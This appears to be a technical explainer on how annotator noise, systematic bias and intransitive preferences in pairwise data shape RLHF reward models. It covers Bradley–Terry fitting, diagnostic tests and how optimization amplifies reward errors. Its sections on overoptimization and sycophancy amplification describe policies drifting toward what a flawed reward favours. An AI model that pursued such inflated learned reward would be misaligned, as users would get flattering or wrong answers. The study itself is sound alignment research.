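# Random error, systematic bias and intransitivity in preference data: what each does to a learned reward

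## How pairwise judgements become a learned reward

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator, either a person or an AI model, chose. Developers of language models use these choices to teach qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as clarity, tact or a sensible level of detail. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) explains stage by stage in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, a language model learns from examples to follow instructions. Then a second model, the reward model, learns from preference data to give any response a single score. Finally, the developers optimize the language model to produce responses that score well.

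That score is the learned reward. The designers care about the true reward, the score they would want a response to have. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so the reward model can learn about it only from the annotators' choices. Those choices contain slips, habits and contradictions, each of which affects the learned reward differently.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A language model writes two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Response A explains in two sentences that the starch in the crumb slowly crystallizes and stiffens. Response B gives the same explanation over four paragraphs, with storage tips and a summary. An annotator reads both and picks A.

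Training uses very little of that judgement. Some collection interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, and an early one at Anthropic offered eight levels. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers still reduced the answer to a binary label for the reward model. The label is also relative, so the chosen response may be wrong if the other was worse.

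To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It ties the chance of each choice to a difference in scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the difference between them is the reward gap. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the gap. If A scores 1 point above B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 1/1.37, so annotators choose A 73% of the time. Other gaps work out as follows.

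| Reward gap in favour of A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of choices that go to A | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Training uses the formula to estimate scores from annotators' choices. The reward model scores each response in a pair, the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.31. If annotators choose A 73 times in 100, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest total. A wider gap would increase the loss on the 27 choices of B by more than it reduced the loss on the 73 choices of A, and a narrower gap would do the opposite.

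With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this procedure recovers the true choice rates if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If they don't, it finds the closest fit that the formula allows, giving more weight to the pairs that annotators compare more often. In both cases, the procedure fits the model to annotators' choices, and the true reward does not appear in the loss.

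The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response does not change its predictions. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ between prompts. A raw reward-model score of 7 for an answer about bread and 4 for an answer about tax law therefore does not mean that the first answer is better.

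Reward gaps also add up. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above a third response C, then A scores 2 above C, and the model predicts that annotators choose A over C 88% of the time. The model therefore requires transitivity (A over B and B over C implies A over C), and the first two gaps also determine how often A is chosen over C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among four assumptions of the model. The others are that one number captures the preference, that only the difference between rewards matters, and that choices on different pairs are independent of each other and of who the annotator is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

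The example of 100 choices on one pair is a simplification, since developers rarely collect 100 judgements of the same two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. The Arena data it cites cover 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for the average chatbot, which is plenty for estimating one score each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to work out scores from features that many responses share, and it can use length as readily as accuracy. Relying on shared features lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but it can also spread an annotator habit, such as preferring longer answers, to every prompt.

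### Applying pressure

Developers then use the reward model to change what the language model produces. The language model is called the base policy before this step and the policy after it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses two common ways to make this change.

The first is KL-penalized training. It adjusts the policy to raise the average learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies produce every response with the same probability and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the base policy would seldom write. The optimization strength, β, governs the trade: a larger β means a weaker penalty and a harder push towards high scores. (Some papers attach the letter β to the penalty itself, so that a larger value means less pressure.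 It is worth checking before comparing numbers.)

Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, with no further training. At N = 1 there is no optimization pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went as high as N = 8,192, where the response kept is a rare one, selected entirely for whatever the reward model scores highly.

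Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because it is used to pick out the good ones. This is right for best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring response whatever the margin. It is less true of KL-penalized training at a fixed β, where doubling every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the optimization strength. Anything in the data that stretches or shrinks the gaps therefore affects this kind of training.

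Both methods optimize only the learned reward. The true reward usually rises with it at first. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### Three ways for the choices to go wrong

Random error is a mistake unrelated to the content of the responses, such as when a tired annotator means to pick response A but clicks on B. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that such mistakes reverse.

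Now suppose that the annotators are attentive but prefer long answers. This preference is partly justified, because some long answers contain more useful information. Consistent bias is the part of a preference for a feature that exceeds the feature's real value. Say that the short answer about bread has a true reward 1 point higher than the long one, but the annotators' bias adds 1.5 points to the long answer for its length alone. They then choose as if the long answer were better by 0.5 points, and pick the short one only 38% of the time. The reward model fits these choices easily and ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

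A model can fit the preference data well and still have learned a systematic bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a theoretical study of annotators with limited time and attention, shows that a steady preference for a familiar format or a concise answer can carry over exactly into Bradley–Terry scores. This reverses the ranking of a pair whenever the preference outweighs the real difference in quality. Lambert's chapter names several biases of this type, including wordiness, formatting, prefix bias, where the opening of a response unduly influences the choice, and sycophancy, where annotators reward flattery or agreement with the user's stated beliefs at the expense of truth.

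An example of the third kind needs another response, C, which explains staleness through a cooking analogy. One third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, or intransitivity, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

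According to Xing, scores that match the choice rates exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the bread example, each two-to-one majority has log-odds of 0.69 in the same direction around the loop, so the sum is 2.08 and no such scores exist. The error lies in assuming that one score per response could describe the group, since no annotator made a slip or favoured something worthless.

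Preferences between two responses can also depend on context, changing with the annotator, the wording or the other options on offer. Annotators whose instructions ask for brevity may prefer A to B, while those whose instructions ask for thoroughness prefer B to A. A score could describe either group, but if the labels are pooled without recording which instructions applied, no single score is right for both. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, Lambert includes dependence on context and framing, along with intransitivity, among the reasons human preferences fail the conditions under which economists can represent them by a single utility function.

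In practice, cyclic preferences are hard to separate from the effects of context. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, where sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. The excess is small but statistically clear (p = 0.008). As Xing acknowledges, it may come from combining votes across different prompts and people, much as the bread cycle came from combining three groups.

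### Randomness that is not error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators still choose B 27% of the time when A scores 1 point higher. These choices are ordinary behaviour under the model, and the reward model needs them to estimate how far apart the two scores are.

If annotators always chose the response with the higher true reward, they would pick A over B every time, whether A's reward was higher by 5 or by 0.05. Their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. With Bradley–Terry annotators, a 95% majority means a gap of 3 and a 62% majority means a gap of 0.5, so how often people disagree reveals the size of the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved more generally that, for sequences of actions, noisy comparisons of this type constrain the reward more tightly than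 noiseless ones.

The randomness can come from differences between annotators rather than carelessness. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from annotators who are each perfectly decisive but weigh responses differently, with the differences following a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. Drawing an annotator at random then makes the choice random, usually with one response more likely to win. The same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the act of choosing is random. One label per pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

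Aouad and colleagues used a large AI reward model in place of human annotators, treated its scores as the true reward, and drew 300,000 labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Of these, 33.6% went to the response with the lower score. All of these reversals came from the random draw, since the experiment had no annotator fatigue and no bias relative to the assumed true reward. An auditor who finds that a third of the labels in a dataset contradict a trusted ranking therefore cannot conclude that a third of them are mistakes, because many may come from pairs that were close.

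This reading of disagreement is fragile. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. Misclicks change that form, so the same choice rate can correspond to different reward gaps. If annotators choose A about 68% of the time, the gap could be 0.78 with no misclicks, or 1 with misclicks flipping 10% of choices.

Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close", where the two responses are about equally good, from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one is much worse but the flaw takes effort to find. Suppose response B contained a false claim about food safety that took ten minutes to check. Annotators with one minute per pair might split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model would then estimate a reward gap of zero. In Xing's model, when attention is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels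 needed to establish which response is better. If annotators pay no attention to the flaw, no number of labels is enough. This seems to me especially worrying for safety, since the flaws that matter most may be among the hardest to spot.

A developer who distrusts a preference dataset can buy more labels, rewrite the annotators' instructions, correct the reward model, stop using a single score, or optimize the policy less. The best choice depends on which errors average out with more labels, which persist, and which grow as the developer optimizes the policy against the learned reward.

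## Telling noise, bias and cycles apart in a dataset

Preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair of responses, and a single label can't show whether the annotator slipped, followed a habit or made a considered choice. To learn which errors are present, a developer has to collect extra labels on pairs chosen for the purpose. They can give the same pair to one annotator twice, give it to several annotators, swap the order of the two responses, compare responses that differ in a single feature, or collect labels for all three pairs among three responses. Each test rules out some explanations, but different errors can produce such similar results that no single test is enough to identify them.

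### What one label leaves open

Suppose an auditor has a trusted ranking of the responses, and 73% of the labels agree with it. This could happen in at least three ways. Annotators may have made no slips and every pair may have had a reward gap of 1, which gives 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The gaps may have been huge, with slips reversing 27% of the labels. Or half the pairs may have been toss-ups, with annotators picking the better response 96% of the time on the other half. The auditor can't distinguish these cases with one label per pair, because a single label doesn't show how often annotators would make the same choice.

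A second label on each pair helps a little by separating the half-and-half dataset, where two labels on the same pair agree 71% of the time, from the other two, where they agree 61% of the time. Small gaps and slips still give identical results, and more labels on the same pairs only make the 73% estimate more precise.

To separate small gaps from slips, the developer needs labels on other pairs. On a pair so lopsided that no attentive annotator would get it wrong, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts almost 100% correct choices, while a 27% slip rate would reduce that to 73%. The developer can also add a third response. Suppose annotators choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time. They should choose A over C 88% of the time if both gaps are 1, but only 73% of the time if slips are responsible. About 60 labels comparing A with C would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

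### Asking the same annotator twice

In a repeat test, an annotator sees the same pair again later, with the earlier answer hidden. If slips reverse each answer independently at flip rate ε, the two answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε².

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use personal information about the user, includes such a test. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. With so few comparisons, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer presumably counted as a mismatch, so some mismatches may not be full reversals. Participants stuck to 34 of 46 "much better" judgements and 17 of 29 "slightly better"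 ones. Careless clicking would affect both groups equally, so the difference suggests that some flips come from close pairs, although it could easily be chance in a sample this small.

AI judges can be given the same question far more times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median question had a rate of only 4% or 6%, depending on the model, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%, so a single flip rate describes these judges poorly. For many of the unstable questions, the judge gave the two responses nearly equal scores when rating them separately. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the figures include the effect of any preference for a position.

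A repeat test can't detect a stable habit, such as always picking the longer response, and an annotator who remembers their earlier answers will also pass it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, recommend showing at least 20 other items before a repeat and using 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. They estimate that repeating 5% of items adds 5% to the cost. Twenty repeats can identify only the worst annotators, because someone who would give the same answer 73% of the time in the long run can score from about 55% to 90%.

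### Asking several annotators

The same formula applies to two annotators whose errors are independent. If they agree on 73% of pairs, then 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.27, so the error rate ε is about 16%.

This calculation assumes that all disagreement comes from independent flips, which is rarely a safe assumption. Biases that annotators share raise their agreement. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people judge advertising in AI responses, split its annotations randomly into halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the preferences estimated from each half. This shows that another sample of similar annotators would give similar answers, but a bias common to all of them would appear in both halves.

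Agreement between annotators falls when they make random slips, but also when they apply different standards. Having each annotator rate the same item twice helps tell these causes apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were in meaning. Agreement between annotators was weak, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each annotator's ratings were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Random slips would have made these repeat ratings unstable too, so much of the disagreement probably came from people applying different standards.

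The options on the form also affect what the dataset records. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several people judged the same 120 pairs and could declare a tie. Among the five annotators retained for the analysis, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice, and the rest were between opposite choices. Without a tie option, the undecided annotators would have had to pick a side, and the dataset would have recorded their guesses as preferences.

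Estimating how often people choose each response takes many labels. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs, which is more than is usual in the field. When preferences are close to evenly split, the standard error with 25 labels is still 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a 60–40 preference from an even split.

### Swapping the order

Suppose an annotator automatically picks the first response in 20% of cases and chooses correctly in the rest. If the developer randomizes the order, the better response comes first in half of those cases, so 10% of all labels are wrong. These errors don't favour any particular kind of response, so in training they have the same effect as randomly flipping 10% of the labels.

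Suppose the interface always shows a new model's response first and the old model's second. The annotator makes no mistakes when the new response is better but chooses wrongly 20% of the time when the old one is. If each model gives the better response half the time, the new one wins 60% of the comparisons. The annotator's errors now create a consistent bias towards the new model and any feature typical of its responses.

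Position preferences of this kind are common in AI annotators. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI annotator agreed with the human label 63.0% of the time when the human's choice came first, and 69.3% when it came second. The effect seems smaller in people. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a preference of about 5 percentage points for the second response, and suggests that annotators may remember the later response better or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons and found that both people and an AI evaluator were more than 90% consistent on average.

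Random error also reverses choices in a swap test. If each judgment independently errs with probability ε, the two answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to a panel of four open-weight AI judges. Swapping the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts across the panel and 78.8% for the judge from the Gemma family, so independent noise can't fully explain the reversals. Rates below 50% are harder to interpret because noise alone could produce them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found rates from 24% to 53% among four AI judges that had to pick a winner.

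The direction of the reversals is more informative than their rate. Noise makes a judge pick the first position both times about as often as the second, but a position preference makes one of these outcomes more common. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the second position both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27. The split was 794 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 to 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

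If reversals mostly favour one position, that is good evidence of bias, but an even split doesn't prove that they are noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used an AI model to repeat political science studies, sent 493 identical requests twice and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the options reversed 8.8% of choices in one study and 8.5% in another, far more than random variation between repeats could explain. The model leaned towards the second position in the first study but had almost no overall lean in the other. Order evidently affected its choices in both studies, in directions that depended on the question.

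The table compares five imaginary groups of annotators, each of which contradicts a trusted ranking on 16% of labels. In every group, the developer randomizes the order separately for each annotator.

| Source of the errors | Agreement of one annotator with an earlier answer, same order | Agreement of two annotators | Choices reversed by swapping the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips on 16% of labels | 73% | 73% | 27%, towards either position |
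| Close pairs, with each choice going against the ranking 16% of the time | 73% | 73% | 27%, towards either position |
| Picking the first response in 32% of cases | 78% | 73% | 32%, always towards the first |
| A shared bias that decides 16% of pairs wrongly | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A 16% minority with consistently opposite views | 100% | 73% | 0% |

Agreement between annotators is 73% in four of the five groups. The only group with perfect scores is the one with the shared bias.

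### Changing one feature

To find a shared bias, the developer has to vary the suspected feature and hold the rest constant. To test for length bias, the developer can pad a response with words that add no information and ask annotators to choose between the two versions. A preference for the longer version is then a bias, and the choice rate gives its size. If annotators pick the padded version 62% of the time, the padding is worth 0.5 points of reward to them.

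*LLMAdBench* used a related design. Annotators compared the same responses with and without a label identifying the advertising, so the difference between the two conditions measures the label's effect. The experiment can't show whether that effect is a bias, because that depends on how much the label should matter.

The method also works on reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) rewrote texts from a preference dataset and scored them again. More positive wording made the reward model more likely to contradict the human label. But rewriting can change more than the intended feature, since a more cheerful version may also be longer or less precise.

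Pairs of identical responses are a useful control. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included such pairs to check that annotators were reading, and in its second round the pairs received the top similarity rating in 15 of 16 judgements. In a preference task, if annotators consistently prefer one of two identical responses, the cause can only be the responses' position or labelling.

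### Judging all three pairs

A cycle can appear only when annotators judge all three pairs among three responses. Most datasets contain few such triples, and random error produces cycles in the labels even when the underlying preferences have none.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each label flips independently with probability ε. The labels form a cycle in one direction if only the label on A and C flips, which has probability ε(1 − ε)². They form a cycle in the other direction if only the other two labels flip, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The total probability of a cycle is therefore ε(1 − ε). A flip rate of 20% turns 16% of transitive triples into cycles, and a flip rate of 50%, equivalent to labeling by coin toss, turns 25% into cycles.

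Noise also hides real cycles. At a flip rate of 20%, a truly cyclic triple looks cyclic only 52% of the time. If 10% of triples were real cycles, the observed rate of cycles would rise from 16% to just under 20%, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 850 triples.

The disagreement rate gives a baseline for the cycle rate. With independent flips, two labels on the same pair disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is twice the rate of chance cycles. If annotators instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with or without added slips, the cycle rate is at most half the average disagreement rate on the same pairs. With score gaps of 1, 1 and 2, for example, 12.7% of triples are cycles, while half the average disagreement rate is 16.6%. A cycle rate clearly above half the disagreement rate is therefore evidence that no single set of scores explains the labels.

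The number of cycles also depends on who judges each triple. In the bread example, with its three groups of annotators, no cycles appear if one annotator judges all three pairs. If a different, randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, 33% of triples are cyclic, well above 22%, which is half the disagreement rate. Running the test both ways shows whether the cycles come from individual annotators' own preferences or from combining the judgments of different annotators. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) splits comparison data mathematically into scores and cycles, and treats the cyclic part as mainly noise and outliers.

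### Published noise rates

Few public datasets include enough repeats for these tests. Researchers have usually estimated noise by counting the labels that contradict a reference, such as an expert or a trained model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected such estimates and put the typical range at 20% to 40%. Estimates for crowd workers comparing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test set, ranged from 19% to 37%.

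HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, shows how much the reference matters. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model that contradicted 25% of the HH-RLHF labels it was trained on. Revel and colleagues found 26% with a public reward model whose training data included the same labels. When they had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of pairs where the reward model had matched the human both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of pairs where the reward model had never matched.

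When two separately trained models disagree with the same label, the label may well be wrong. *RLTHF* offers some support for this, since policies improved more when trained on labels flipped to match its reward model. But language models may also share preferences that people don't have. In Gao and colleagues' table, AI labels on the same dataset have a noise rate of 28% to 30%, measured against the human labels. So a similar amount of disagreement counts as human error in one study and AI error in another.

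In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions. The estimates were 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, a dataset of human preferences from Stanford. Both are probably too high. The count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is exactly twice the number of pairs, which suggests that the analysis labelled each response as good or bad by itself. A chosen response in one pair may be worse than a rejected response in another, so Cleanlab could flag labels even when the pair is ranked correctly.

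| Dataset | Labels counted as noise | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, crowd workers | 19–37% | Other judgements treated as correct, such as experts' (Gao and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) |
| HH-RLHF | 26% | Public reward model (Revel and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 20% | Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) |
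| SHP | 48% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 6% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| HelpSteer | 4% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |

All of these methods count honest disagreement and close calls as noise. The 25% rate for HH-RLHF could arise without any annotator mistakes, since close calls alone produced a higher rate in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues. Low rates show that a model can predict the labels, but they don't rule out bias, because a model could also predict the labels if the annotators shared a simple bias.

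### Answers without settled preferences

Even an attentive annotator may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four types of annotation response. A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because the task requires an answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems salient, so different wording may change the answer. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may be unsettled.

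Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts do not correspond one-to-one to noise, bias and context. Non-attitudes behave like random error when the order is random. Constructed preferences depend on context but still carry some information about what the annotator cares about. Artifacts can be random or systematic, depending on the fault. Consistency tests also miss differences in how annotators interpret the criterion, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues stress. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading with perfect consistency.

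Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings, so a person can change a score without changing which of two responses they prefer. The first is PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses. In 136 (20%) of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In an appendix, the figure is 55% for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

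Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different ratings to the same prompt and response from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. In one of the artifact cases, the response merely repeated the prompt and was rated 47 once and 1 another time.

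The inconsistency is real, but the classification depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. Inattention would produce the same scores. Because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to the whole dataset.

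The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts and regard disagreement about them as partly a matter of values. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs.

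They judged three of these pairs equivalent apart from wording, yet 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt should have been rated more harmful, but 7.9% of annotators put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

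Comparing average ratings helps distinguish random error from bias when inconsistency rates are similar. About 24% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two reactor prompts, and 22% did so between two questions about reverse-engineering software. The changes on the software questions mostly cancelled out, and the averages differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts, one wording scored 14.9 points higher on average. The software result looks like random error, while the reactor result looks like a systematic effect of wording, which adding annotators would not remove. This is only one pair, though, and a critic could argue that "ignoring alarms" really does describe a more dangerous request.

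### Does filtering inconsistent annotators prove bias?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotator inconsistency in PluriHarms biases the results towards permissive judgements. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

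Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the consistent half reversed 17 (11%) of the 150 verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The published 18.6% matches only the sum of the two, 28 prompts.

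The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as criminal activity, by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings, without using repeated items. But prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about crime range from a history question to a request for instructions. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent, while one who gives all five 80 because the topic is alarming looks perfectly consistent, and also harsher. Part of the 13-point difference may therefore come from some people judging the specific request and others judging its topic.

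Random error can also shift ratings in one direction, because the scale has ends. Suppose an annotator would rate a prompt 80 but answers at random 40% of the time. If random answers average 50, the annotator's average falls to 68. On a prompt that deserves 20, the same error rate raises the average to 32. Comparing the two halves of the annotators separately on mild and severe prompts would therefore help distinguish noise from bias. Noise should pull ratings towards the middle on both kinds of prompt, whereas a permissive bias should lower them on both.

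Small panels can also be expected to produce some reversed verdicts by chance. If 60% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five drawn from the same people will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Averaging over many simulated panels reduces this problem, but a fair baseline would still be the number of reversals between two random halves of the annotators.

Even a shift larger than that baseline would show only that the excluded annotators had different views. To call the difference a bias, the researchers would need evidence that the remaining annotators were closer to the truth, such as expert judgements of the same prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

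## Which reward errors does optimization amplify?

A flaw in a preference dataset reaches users only after developers optimize a policy against the reward model. Optimization weakens the effect of some flaws and amplifies others until they shape almost every response. The outcome depends on which of the base policy's responses receive undeserved reward, and the formula for the optimized policy gives the exact relationship.

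### How optimization reweights responses

In KL-penalized training, the penalty subtracted from the average learned reward is 1/β times the KL divergence. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The average reward changes in proportion to the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes in proportion to 1/β times the difference between log(π(A)/π₀(A)) and log(π(B)/π₀(B)), where π₀ is a response's probability under the base policy and π its probability under the new one. At the best policy no such move helps, so the two changes are equal for every pair of responses. Only one policy satisfies this condition:

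π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Optimization multiplies the base probability of each response by a weight, exp(β × r(y)), then divides by Z, the average weight under the base policy, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the bread example, length bias gave the long answer a learned reward 0.5 points higher than the short one, although its true reward was 1 point lower. If the base policy writes only these two answers, equally often, the long answer's share rises to 62% at β = 1, 88% at β = 4 and 99% at β = 10, so the average true reward falls from the start.

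Shapira and colleagues turned the formula into a test for any behaviour. Let g(y) equal 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's responses. A behaviour grows exactly when the responses that show it carry more than the average weight. They used the identity to study agreement with users' false beliefs, but it holds for any bounded quantity.

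The identity also applies to the true reward. With the current policy as the starting point, it implies that a slight increase in β raises the average true reward if the true and learned rewards covary positively across that policy's responses. Overoptimization starts when that covariance turns negative. A reward model can therefore agree well with the true reward on the base policy's responses and still fail later, on responses that the base policy seldom produced.

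At small β, whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on whether the responses that show it score higher on average than the rest. At larger β, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose 10% of responses contain an invented citation. The reward model gives 95% of these a score of −1, but the other 5% look so scholarly that they score 4. All other responses score 0. Responses with invented citations score −0.75 on average, and their share falls slightly to 9.5% at β = 0.5, but rises to 25% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 2. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the lightly optimized policy, would expect the problem to shrink.

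The size of the change also depends on how often the base policy shows the behaviour. Optimization can't raise the probability of a response from zero, and a very rare behaviour needs a much larger weight to become common.

For best-of-N, the weight depends on a response's rank. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. Shapira and colleagues showed that

change in the behaviour's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

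The exponent N − 1 makes the weight negligible except at the highest scores. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. At N = 8,192, more than half come from the top 0.01%.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive a practical test from this weighting. They plot the average true reward at each rank of the learned reward. If the curve never falls, increasing N never lowers the average true reward. If it turns down near the top, best-of-N may start to lose true reward once N is large enough to reach the downturn, roughly N = 100 for a fault in the top 1%. A benchmark that averages over all responses could easily miss such a fault.

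### Fresh error and fixed error

If a scorer rates the same response twice, a fresh error is redrawn each time, so the two scores may differ, whereas a fixed error repeats. A trained reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, including any error in that score.

An annotator's misclick is random, but if a reward model is trained on the wrong label, any effect on the model's scores is fixed after training. Scoring a response again doesn't remove that effect. Averaging the scores of several separately trained reward models, called an ensemble, can remove only the part of the error that the models don't share.

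The distinction between fresh and fixed errors matters most in training, where a policy generates similar responses thousands of times. Fresh errors with the same average for every response shift every expected score by the same amount, so they cancel in the formula for the optimized policy. Best-of-N scores each candidate only once, so a fresh error can distort its selection as much as a fixed one unless developers average several scores for each candidate.

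### Random mistakes by automatic checkers

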